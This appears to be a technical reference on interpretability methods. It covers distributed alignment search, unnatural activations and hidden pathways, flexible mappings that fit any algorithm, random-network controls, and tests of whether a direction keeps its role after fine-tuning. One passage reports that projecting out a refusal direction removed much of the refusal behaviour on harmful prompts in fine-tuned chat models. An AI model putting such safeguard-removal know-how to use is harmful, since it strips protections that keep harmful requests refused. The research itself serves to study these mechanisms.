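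The same thing happens in the residual stream, at the 4,300 of 18,221 sites where Tanyel and Ayvaz found an effect of DAS but no significant positive effect of whole-state patching. Most of the effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect and nine in ten below 43%. As with "cherished" in the movie review, the swaps worked largely through attention, and holding the attention weights fixed removed about three quarters of the summed effect. Nobody knows whether some real inputs could activate the same pathways, and Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their comparison doesn't show whether the effects are an illusion or reflect hidden structure.

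### Activations that no real input produces

In the three-unit network, every real activation has the form (x, 0, x), so no input produces (3, 2, 1). Copying only part of an activation from a real input can still create an activation that no input produces, because the copied part and the remaining part may never occur together.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical class whose activations all lie within a circle of radius 1. If an experimenter takes the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the class. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes contains the result of every such swap.

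They then examined three methods in language models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and Boundless DAS. They compared the edited activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

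A conclusion can still be right when the swap produces an unnatural activation. The accepted swap of h3 produces (1, 0, 5), which is as impossible as (3, 2, 1), but this does no harm because the output doesn't depend on the mismatch in h1. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the later computation that a claim is about. In symbols, a change v is harmless for a later computation ψ if ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every natural activation h.

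A divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is one that natural activations leave inactive. Grant and colleagues give a network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active:

- u1 = ReLU(0.75 h1 + 0.25 h2 + 0.5 h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The first class A activation turns on u1 and the second turns on u2. Neither class turns on u3.

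The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to either class B activation changes the answer to A, so the experiment appears to succeed both times. For the first activation, the change comes entirely from u3, whereas for the second, u1 causes it, as it might for a natural input.

An edit can also seem safe in one context and produce an abnormal output in another. In an extended version of this network, the same edit produces class A in some contexts and a third class in others, even though natural inputs would not produce that third class there. Testing every context is impossible in practice.

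As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to the training of DAS. For each swap, they average natural activations in which the high-level variables have the values the swap should produce, then penalize the edited activation for differing from that average. In the Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, small penalties reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering IIA.

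Grant and colleagues also tried a version of the loss that penalizes only differences along the learned directions. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this loss alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes not used in training. But the loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and they stress that a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway.

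### Looking for wrong mechanisms where the answer is known

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful swaps use the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Without a swap, these pathways were inactive on every test prompt. A successful swap had depended on them if it stopped working when they were switched off.

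The experimenters tested two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. They first checked whether unusual activations at the site of the swap could reveal that a swap had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model. Swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did, perhaps because a small change is enough to trigger a planted pathway.

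A test on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later MLP unit to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. When a pathway drove individual units outside their normal ranges, this test ranked a swap that succeeded through the wrong mechanism above a genuine success 82% to 100% of the time. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

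DAS often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successful swaps relied mainly on them when the pathways were of the kinds visible in single units. On the agreement task, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A training penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share on GPT-2's pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, with modestly fewer successful swaps. But when the experimenters prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, nearly all of its remaining successes on this task still used the planted pathways.

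These results show that DAS will use a hidden pathway if a convenient one exists, but they don't show how often models have one. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied heavily on units outside their normal ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the agreement task looked suspicious when DAS could not use the most obvious directions.

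The low rate is some evidence, though limited, that the problem is uncommon. When planted pathways kept each unit within its range, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen also swapped activations only in the residual stream, so they did not test the MLP hidden units where Makelov and colleagues found their example.

### What a direction could do and what it does

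A direction's possible role is what setting it to some value would cause, while its actual role is what its variation across ordinary runs causes. Suppose a swap along a truth direction makes a model call a false statement true. This shows that the direction can control the answer, but not that the model's answers normally depend on it. Knowing the possible role may be enough for someone who wants to steer the model. It also matters if a developer plans further training, since fine-tuning could put a dormant pathway to use.

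Several checks can narrow the gap between the two:

- **Swap the whole site.** If one direction changes the output and the whole activation doesn't, on pairs that differ only in the variable under test, the network probably doesn't produce that effect there.
- **Separate the connected part.** In an MLP, swap only the part of the direction that the output weights can read, rescaled to length one. A large loss of effect is a warning. Rescaling matters because otherwise even a swap along the entire difference between two activations would seem to lose part of its effect.
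- **Prefer the residual stream.** Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it, so no signal at that token can bypass the swap. This makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out, since swaps there also activated Liu and Chen's planted pathways.
- **Choose the direction in another way.** *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a search for parts of the activation that are nearly independent of each other, without rewarding a large effect on the output. Nearly independent parts should also be safer to recombine.
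- **Trace the writers and readers.** Find out which components change the direction's value on ordinary inputs and which later components respond to it. This is the most direct evidence of an actual role, but it requires some knowledge of the mechanism.
- **Search a random component.** If DAS finds an equally effective direction after the experimenter randomizes the component's weights, the original result says little about what that component learned.
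- **Measure divergence at the site and later.** *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edited activations in Gemma 3 were 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. The edits also caused similar shifts at several tokens but affected the output at only one, which argues against general disruption. Liu and Chen's results show why an experimenter should check later layers too.
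- **Test other contexts.** An edit that looks harmless on one kind of prompt may activate a hidden pathway on another.

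## How freely the mapping may be chosen

Distributed alignment search (DAS) considers only rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible function of the activations, meaning one that can be undone. With that much freedom, a researcher can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that some invertible function makes every interchange intervention succeed if five conditions hold:

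- One could put all possible inputs in a list, even an endless one, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, and for each possible answer, some activation would make the network give that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in the right order and at least one spare unit per layer.
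- The network answers correctly when nobody intervenes.

None of these conditions concerns how the network computes its answers, and they are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition.

A small example shows why the proof works. Suppose a layer has two units, and the researcher's function turns the activation for input *a* into (1, 1) and the activation for input *b* into (2, 2). Either coordinate alone identifies the input. With *a* as the base and *b* as the source, swapping the first coordinate gives (2, 1). No input produces this combination, so the researcher can choose which activation it turns back into. Its coordinates also identify the source and the base, so the researcher can work out what the algorithm would output and choose an activation that makes the network output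 the same.

Every other swap works the same way. The combinations are countable, like the whole numbers, while uncountably many activations lead to each answer. Each combination can therefore have its own activation, which keeps the function invertible. For algorithms with several steps, Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer.

The resulting function is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to give each input a distinct activation and be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

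### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that gradient descent can find it. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which can learn complicated invertible functions. They used the indirect object identification task, the one with Mary and John at the store, and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second.

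Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% on models of every size with random weights. These models can't do the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition. A perfect score is possible because the swaps combine two sentences, and the learned function can turn the combination into whatever activation gives the right answer.

The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the mapping, IIA was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. With rotations, IIA came close to perfect only in the fully trained model and roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

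In the "same relation?" task, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of function for an algorithm that stores the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too weak, since the activations seemed to contain the object's identity. In practice, then, a flexible mapping can fail to fit an algorithm, but it fits far too many for a high IIA to show that the network uses the algorithm.

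### The rock that runs every program

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) that computation becomes trivial under simple accounts of it. Suppose a rock warming in the sun passes through three physical states, and a program passes through the states A, B and A. If we pair the rock's first and third states with A and its second with B, the rock counts as running the program. If any pairing is allowed, the rock also counts as running every other three-step program.

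David Chalmers answered that the pairing has to preserve causal structure. Even if the rock had been in a different state, it would still have to move to the state the program prescribes next. The program's states also have several parts, and each must correspond to its own part of the physical system. A rock almost certainly doesn't meet these requirements.

Interchange interventions test for this kind of structure, but the theorem shows that passing them isn't enough if a researcher may define the parts with any invertible function. Requiring the parts to be actual units of the network would keep the theorem from applying, but it would also exclude rotated directions, and trained networks seldom store a variable in its own units. So researchers have to allow some functions, and they disagree about which ones.

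### Is linearity principled or convenient?

Most researchers allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. The best evidence for this restriction comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues used the formula "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r are each true if two objects match. One algorithm computes the two "and" parts and then combines them. Another computes the equivalent formula "q and (p or r)". They trained two networks, one to use each algorithm, then searched both networks for both algorithms. The table gives the approximate IIA in percent at the layer where they had trained each network to implement its algorithm.

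| Algorithm the network learned | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p and q) or (q and r) | (p and q) or (q and r) | 100 | 100 |
| (p and q) or (q and r) | q and (p or r) | 75 | almost 100 |
| q and (p or r) | q and (p or r) | 100 | 100 |
| q and (p or r) | (p and q) or (q and r) | 65 | 100 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times. The reversible network made the two algorithms look equally good, although the experimenters had trained the model to use at most one of them.

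Later layers can read any direction in the representation directly. A rotation can't compute whether two objects match, because that isn't a linear function of the objects. If a rotation isolates the result of the comparison, some earlier part of the network has probably computed it, whereas a reversible network used as the mapping can compute it without that earlier step.

But networks may not store every variable linearly, and small networks are known to store some in other ways. In the "same relation?" network, rotations scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, while reversible networks scored almost perfectly in all three. The third layer may no longer have kept the separate comparisons, or it may have kept them in a form that no rotation can isolate. A researcher who has assumed linearity can't tell from the low score which explanation is right.

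Rotations aren't entirely reliable either. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suggest that rotations too may partly learn the task. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues find linearity intuitively plausible but admit they cannot justify it formally. It seems to be a working assumption that has done well where researchers could check it. One alternative is to report the simplest function that reaches a given IIA. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, reversible networks with only one or two layers eventually reached a perfect score too. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity a gain in IIA is worth. Researchers argued over the same issue when deciding how powerful a probe should be, and they never settled it.

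### Accepting the result as a fact about control

Geiger and colleagues suggest a more positive reading. The proof shows how to edit a network so that it behaves as if it were running the algorithm, and the edits can change one variable without changing the others. On one influential view, explaining a system means knowing what would happen if one changed parts of it. By that standard, it could be good news that such edits exist for every network that does a task.

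This is a reasonable position for someone who wants to control a model, but it doesn't help much with identifying functional roles. No part of the untrained Pythia models functions to record which name is repeated, since they can't do the task, yet the edits succeed. In the terms of the previous section, the recipe concerns possible roles and doesn't establish which roles are actual.

The control may also be hard to achieve. The lookup table in the proof needs an entry for every possible swap, so anyone using the recipe has to learn an approximation. For the smallest untrained Pythia model, the training loss stayed flat for thousands of steps before suddenly dropping. Geiger and colleagues concede that such difficulty might make one reluctant to accept the edits as good explanations.

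### Requiring the mapping to predict new behavior

For a single, precisely defined behavior, Geiger and colleagues see little reason to demand more than a successful mapping. But researchers usually want to know what a model will do on untested inputs. A good mapping should then help predict this, as in the earlier example of the child and the arrows.

Sutter and colleagues ran a version of this test. In their main experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When they tested on different names, they could no longer find a working function for the untrained model. For the trained model, reversible networks still reached a perfect score, and rotations scored fairly high. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one without assuming linearity.

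Testing the mapping on new inputs of the same kind may not be enough, though. In the experiment with the formula, the objects were lists of random numbers, so the test set contained only objects that the mapping hadn't been trained on. The reversible network still matched the wrong algorithm almost perfectly, presumably because it had learned a general way to compare objects. A demanding test has to change the inputs in a way the mapping wasn't trained to handle.

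Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made such changes. They used variables located with DAS to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the variable's value.
2. Copy this value into runs on several questions that the model is known to answer correctly.
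3. Check how reliably the outputs change as the algorithm predicts.
4. If they usually do, predict that the model's answer to the new question is right.

The experimenters scored each method by how often it ranked a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two bounds. A probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to recognize correct answers, scored 0.955 on ordinary questions but only 0.627 after the currency format was changed. The method based on swaps fell from 0.907 to 0.856. On indirect object identification with names in another language, the swap method scored 0.997, while the best method that didn't use the located variables scored 0.767.

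Across ten such changes, the swap-based method came first eight times and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods. But on an instruction-following task with longer prompts, it scored 0.860, lower than the 0.931 from using the model's confidence in its own answer.

These results support the idea that a causal variable can help predict how a model handles unfamiliar inputs. They don't show that linear mappings predict better than flexible ones, because Huang and colleagues used only linear ones. Even a real variable can fail to predict correctness on changed inputs. Some representations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

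### How many explanations fit one small network

Even when mappings are strictly limited, many may still work. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check a very large number of possible explanations.

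The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then tried to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

Next they started from the algorithm, as causal abstraction does. They tried only two algorithms and assigned each variable to a group of units, without rotating anything. They found 159 different mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

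As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

The counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with a backup copy does contain the algorithm twice. Training a network on several logical functions at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so they might be less ambiguous than these networks. However, the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

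Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that any of them may do for someone who only wants to predict or control the network. But the ambiguity matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a particular direction still has the same function.

### What a random network scores

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar control for neural networks, which is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights. One then computes

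p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The same paper describes probes that predict from BERT's activations whether a movie review is positive. In every layer, they did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat those trained on the randomized copies only in the middle layers. This comparison measures what training has added, so the other layers may still contain the information. Much of it is already present in each token's initial embedding and can survive a pass through random layers.

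The control also works for IIA. If a reversible network scores 100% on the trained model and on every random one, p is 1, so the trained model's perfect score is no evidence. Rotations would give a lower p in the Pythia experiment, because they came close to a perfect score only after training.

For a comparison across fine-tuning, though, a fully random network is a weak control. The models before and after fine-tuning have both been trained at length, so both could pass while using different algorithms. A stricter control is a model known to do the same task in another way, like the two networks trained on the formula. If the mapping finds the same algorithm in that model, it can't show that fine-tuning left the algorithm unchanged. An experimenter could also randomize only the layers after the direction, to see whether the result depends on what those layers have learned.

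### Fixing the restriction before comparing two models

Suppose a researcher finds a variable in the original model, searches the fine-tuned model afresh, and gets an IIA of 100% both times. If the mapping is a reversible network, this result is no evidence that the two models work the same way, because a researcher who refits such a flexible mapping to each model could find a match between almost any two. The two networks trained on different versions of the formula would pass the same test.

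Keeping the flexible mapping unchanged would probably cause the opposite mistake. A lookup table like the one in the proof depends on the original model's exact activations and on how its later layers respond to them. Fine-tuning changes both a little even if the variable keeps its role, and that could make the swaps fail.

Rotations reduce these dangers but do not remove them. If several directions work equally well in the original model, DAS might find one before fine-tuning and another afterwards, even though the representation has not changed. Running the search several times on the original model, from different random starts, shows how much the result varies without fine-tuning.

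Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a claim about a model's internals should state what quantity it is about, which interventions it covers and which explanations the evidence can't tell apart. For a comparison of two models, an experimenter should at least fix the following before looking at the fine-tuned one:

- the algorithm and the variable
- the layer and token
- the kind of function, and the number of directions to swap
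- the training data and the number of attempts
- the IIA that counts as success

A researcher who can change the restriction on the mapping after a failed test can keep loosening it until the fine-tuned model passes. If one direction doesn't work, the researcher can try ten, then a hundred, then a reversible network, and one of these will probably succeed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lets researchers choose the restriction, as long as they report it as an assumption rather than a finding.

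Testing predictions on new inputs could provide a further check, but the test has to use the fine-tuned model. Huang and colleagues changed the questions but not the model's weights, so their results don't show whether a variable found before fine-tuning still predicts the model's answers afterwards. Geiger and colleagues note that an explanation meant to cover fine-tuning will generally have to take account of how the model learns, which no mapping fitted to the original model does.

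## How to compare a direction's role before and after fine-tuning

Suppose swapping activations along a direction changes the original model's output as an algorithm predicts. After fine-tuning, the same direction may keep that role, another direction may take it over, or there may be no direction at that place in the network that plays it.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) distinguishes whether a concept can still be decoded after fine-tuning, whether the same vector still separates inputs with the concept from those without it, and whether the same causal computation still implements it. A probe can't settle the third question, which requires interventions.

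### Two tests and what they hold fixed

The frozen-direction test applies the direction found in the original model, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. The base and source activations both come from the fine-tuned model. The refit test repeats the search in the fine-tuned model to check whether any direction there plays the same role.

The main argument for freezing, made by Xun, is that if the direction, the size of the edit and the rule for choosing the site are the same at every checkpoint, any difference in the result must come from the model. If the intervention is learned separately at each checkpoint, the difference may come from the search instead. But the frozen-direction test can fail because the concept has moved to a slightly different direction, even if it does exactly the same job there, so an experimenter needs both tests.

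Both tests must use the same high-level model, the same variable in it, and the same inputs before and after fine-tuning. Matching the inputs is difficult because experimenters often keep only those that a model answers correctly, and fine-tuning changes which inputs those are. The main comparison should use the inputs that the model answers correctly both before and after fine-tuning, with results for the rest reported separately.

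The site should also stay fixed at first. If fine-tuning has changed the prompt format, the experimenter has to decide which token in the new format corresponds to the original one. The experimenter can then reasonably search other layers, but this tests whether the role has moved. Finding the role in another layer doesn't support a claim that it remains at the original site.

The choice of output measure matters because fine-tuning can change the baseline. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two chat models on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn. At each stage they recomputed the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, at a fixed layer and token position, and projected it out of every residual-stream activation. They then measured the share of refusals this removed on 60 new harmful prompts.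 One version of Mistral-7B refused only 15% of these prompts before the edit, so its score of −29% means that the edit raised its refusal rate by only a few percentage points.

Their results for Llama-3-8B show why a refitted direction needs an intervention of its own:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Cosine with the original direction | Refusals removed by erasing its own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 69% |
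| Fine-tuned on the tasks alone | 0.89 | 65% |
| Fine-tuned with examples of refusals mixed in | 0.83 | 6% |

The last version refused almost every harmful prompt, and its refitted direction was still fairly close to the original one. Yet it could refuse almost as well without that direction. Other directions or layers may have taken over the role, or they may have become able to perform it when the direction is erased. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it erased one direction per model and didn't swap values.

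Before freezing a direction, an experimenter should check that it had the role in the first place. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for the direction that Llama-2-7B uses for a person's year of birth. They swapped the value on a direction between two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and compared the decade the model then expected with the source's decade. An ordinary least-squares probe read the birth year better than the other methods did, but swapping along its direction left the squared error at 13.7, exactly what it was with no swap. A ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, brought the error down to 7.1, and distributed alignment search (DAS) to 6.4. (They fitted and scored the probes on the same 8,000 prompts, which flatters the first probe's reading.)

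Their explanation is that, for each principal component of the activations, the least-squares weight is

weight = covariance with the concept / variance of the component

In ordinary regression, a component that hardly varies can get a huge weight from a tiny chance correlation. Ridge regression keeps such weights small by adding a constant to the denominator of each weight. If an experimenter freezes a direction fitted without ridge and finds that it does nothing after fine-tuning, that result isn't due to fine-tuning.

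### A worked illustration

The following example is this reference's own and doesn't describe any real model. Let *c* be the concept and *s* an unrelated feature. They are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let u, v and w be perpendicular directions of length one. The original model has the activation and output

h = c u + s v
output = sign(3 u·h + v·h) = sign(3c + s)

Since 3c always outweighs s, the output is c. Swapping along u between two inputs with opposite c replaces the base's c with the source's, so the output always changes to the source's c. Erasing u leaves sign(s), which equals c half the time.

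Here are four ways in which fine-tuning might change this network:

- **(a)** Earlier layers copy c to w, and later layers read only w. Now h = c u + s v + c w, and the output is sign(w·h).
- **(b)** Earlier layers copy c to w, and later layers read both copies. The activation is the same as in (a), and the output is sign(3 u·h + 3 w·h + v·h).
- **(c)** Earlier layers write the wrong sign on u for a random quarter of inputs. Later layers are unchanged.
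- **(d)** The concept and its readout both rotate by 60° from u toward w. With r = 0.5 u + 0.87 w, the activation is h = c r + s v, and the output is sign(3 r·h + v·h).

The table gives the results for the frozen direction u, in percent. The score is the number inside the sign function. For pairs that differ in c but not in s, the last column compares the average change in the score from a swap along u with the average change from whole-state patching.

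| Model | Probe accuracy on u | Successful swaps along u | Accuracy after erasing u | Share of the whole-state effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| (a) Only the copy is read | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| (b) Both copies are read | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| (c) Wrong sign on a quarter | 75 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| (d) Rotation by 60° | 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 |

In (a), a probe still works perfectly because earlier layers still write c on u. Nothing downstream reads it, so swapping or erasing it doesn't change the answer.

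In (b), a swap along u makes the copy on u disagree with the copy on w. Their contributions cancel, so s determines the output, which matches the source half the time. Erasing u does not hurt performance, because the copy on w is enough. An experimenter who only erased u would conclude that it was useless, although it supplies half of the effect.

In (d), a base with c = −1 and a source with c = +1 have values of −0.5 and +0.5 on u, so the swap adds one unit of u. That raises the value on r only from −1 to −0.5. The concept's part of the score goes from −3 to −1.5, and since s can add at most 1, the output stays at −1.

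For a rotation by angle θ, swapping along u has cos²θ times the effect of swapping the whole state, but the success rate changes in jumps. With the weights in this example, every swap succeeds up to about 35°, half succeed between 35° and 55°, and none succeed beyond that. The frozen-direction score can therefore be perfect despite a sizable rotation, or zero when the direction still has some influence.

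### Telling a takeover from a rotation

The first three columns of the table are the same for (a) and (d), though in (a) the old direction holds a leftover copy and in (d) the whole arrangement has rotated. The refit test alone can't distinguish the two cases, since it succeeds in both. It can return w in (a) and r in (d), and swaps along either direction succeed every time.

(a) and (d) give different results when the experimenter erases the refitted direction and reads u again. In (a), erasing w leaves c u + s v, so the old probe still reads c with 100% accuracy. In (d), the value the old probe read on u was part of r, so erasing r leaves only s v. The value on u is then always 0, and c is no longer readable.

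This works only if the refit finds w or r itself, and passing the swaps doesn't guarantee that. In (a), every direction between 22.5° and 112.5° from u toward w passes all the swaps. That range includes the direction halfway between u and w, and erasing it removes both copies, which makes (a) look like (d). The training penalty that Grant and colleagues proposed for unnatural activations would favor this halfway direction, because a swap along it changes both copies, while a swap along w makes them disagree, which no real input does. (d) can also be mistaken for (a), because erasing a refitted direction slightly off r leaves a trace of c that a probe may still read.

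The last column of the table avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the refit. A swap along u has no effect on the score in (a) and a quarter of the whole-state effect in (d). In a real network, the experimenter would have to compare such a small share with the effects of random directions, but the share is better evidence than a success rate that is zero in both cases.

In case (b), u and w always hold the same value, so one can describe them equally well as two copies of a concept or as a single concept that has rotated by 45° and grown longer. No swap or erasure at this site can show which description is right. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to find an input, or a change to an earlier layer, that alters one copy and not the other. If there is none, "two directions share the role" and "the role has moved halfway" describe the same fact.

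Case (c) changes only the upstream role. The later layers still give the same output for any given values on u and v, so they rely on u as much as before. The direction now misrepresents c on a quarter of inputs, which lowers the model's own accuracy to 75%. The success rate is also 75%, because the scoring compares the output with the source's true c. If the experimenter instead compares it with the value that the source actually had on u, the success rate returns to 100%.

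A reversed readout changes only the downstream role. Suppose the later layers compute sign(−3 u·h + v·h). The probe scores 100% and the swaps score 0%, as in (a), but here every swap changes the output to the opposite of the source's c. Experimenters should therefore count how often the output changes at all, as well as how often it changes to the predicted answer.

### Swapping values between the two models

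Another way to separate upstream from downstream changes is to take the value on u from a source input in one model and insert it into a run of the other. In the illustration, with (c) as the fine-tuned model, the success rates in percent are:

| Where the value comes from | Inserted into the original model | Inserted into the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned model | 75 | 75 |

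The score depends on which model produced the value and not on which model receives it, so the change is upstream. With the reversed readout, the columns would differ instead, because every value would work in the original model and none would work in the fine-tuned one.

This procedure has no learned parameters, but it assumes that both models use the same scale. If fine-tuning moves the normal values on u from around 0 to around 10, a value from the original model will be far outside the range that the fine-tuned model's later layers normally receive. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such a case in a Gemma 3 model, whose activations had shifted so much that replacing them with the original model's along any direction was disruptive. The effect of replacing them along one direction was therefore hard to interpret without a baseline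 from other directions.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, handles differences in direction and scale by learning them. The method, MAS, extends DAS to two or more models. Each model gets its own rotation and its own scaling factor, which together form a matrix Q. To carry a variable from model *j* into model *i*, the experimenter computes

h_new = Q_i⁻¹ [ (I − D) Q_i h_base + D Q_j h_source ]

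D keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero, and I − D does the reverse. As in DAS, the experimenter swaps coordinates in the rotated space and converts the result back, but here the new values come from another model.

Training adjusts both matrices on four kinds of swap at once, one within each model and one from each model to the other. Grant reports the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of the worst of the four, which is a cautious choice for a claim that two models match. A comparison across fine-tuning should instead report all four scores, because their pattern shows what has changed.

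MAS can find a difference that refitting a test to each network separately would miss. Grant trained small recurrent networks to see a row of symbols and then produce a number of responses that depended on how many symbols there were. One task required as many responses as symbols, another required that number rounded to the nearest multiple of three, and a third required its remainder after division by four. DAS found a variable for number in networks trained on each task. But the values transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks than DAS's scores within each network would have allowed, which showed that the networks didn't encode numbers in the same way.

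Grant also compared versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic. Transfer worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. This is a proof of concept for the behavior as a whole and doesn't locate a direction for toxicity. It also compares the fine-tuned models with each other, not with the original.

### How model stitching differs

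Model stitching is an older method that also connects two networks. An experimenter takes the early layers of one network, the sender, and the later layers of another, the receiver, and trains a small layer between them while both halves stay frozen. If the combined network does about as well as the receiver did alone, the two original networks count as functionally similar at the point where they were joined.

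Stitching maps activations only from sender to receiver and replaces the receiver's entire activation, so the trained layer can draw on information that the sender doesn't use. For example, if you stitch the early layers of network (a) to the later layers of the original model, the trained layer can read c from u and reach 100% accuracy, although (a) doesn't use u. MAS can't rely on u alone, because it also requires swaps within (a) to work, and swaps along u fail there.

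A stitch also needs to produce only one adequate activation for each answer and doesn't have to reproduce the other ways the receiver's activations normally vary. In Grant's counting networks, DAS and MAS needed about four dimensions to carry the behavior, while a stitch was nearly perfect with two. MAS is stricter, although Grant concedes that it may not remove all irrelevant activity from the part it swaps.

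### What a successful transfer proves

A successful transfer proves that the receiver's later layers can produce the predicted outputs from the sender's information after the map converts it. The two networks may still have extracted different information, because a trained map can supply the missing connection.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu demonstrate this with image classifiers in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025). The receiver was trained to recognize grayscale handwritten digits and was 99.0% accurate. The sender was trained only on patches of solid color. They trained and tested the stitch on such patches too, so no information about digit shape could reach the receiver. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer where they joined the two. The stitch had learned to turn each color into an activation that the receiver classifies as some digit.

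They then replaced the sender with random noise arranged in ten clusters, one for each class, and the stitch again did as well as the receiver. This is possible because a linear map can send ten cluster centers to any ten activations, as long as the centers are linearly independent, and random points in a high-dimensional space almost always are.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues had already seen a sign of this in *Model Stitching* (2023). They could connect a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy, and they suspected that the stitch was producing a different representation from the one the receiving network normally gets, but one that gave similar results. A failed stitch isn't conclusive either, as Smith and colleagues point out, because training may have missed a map that works.

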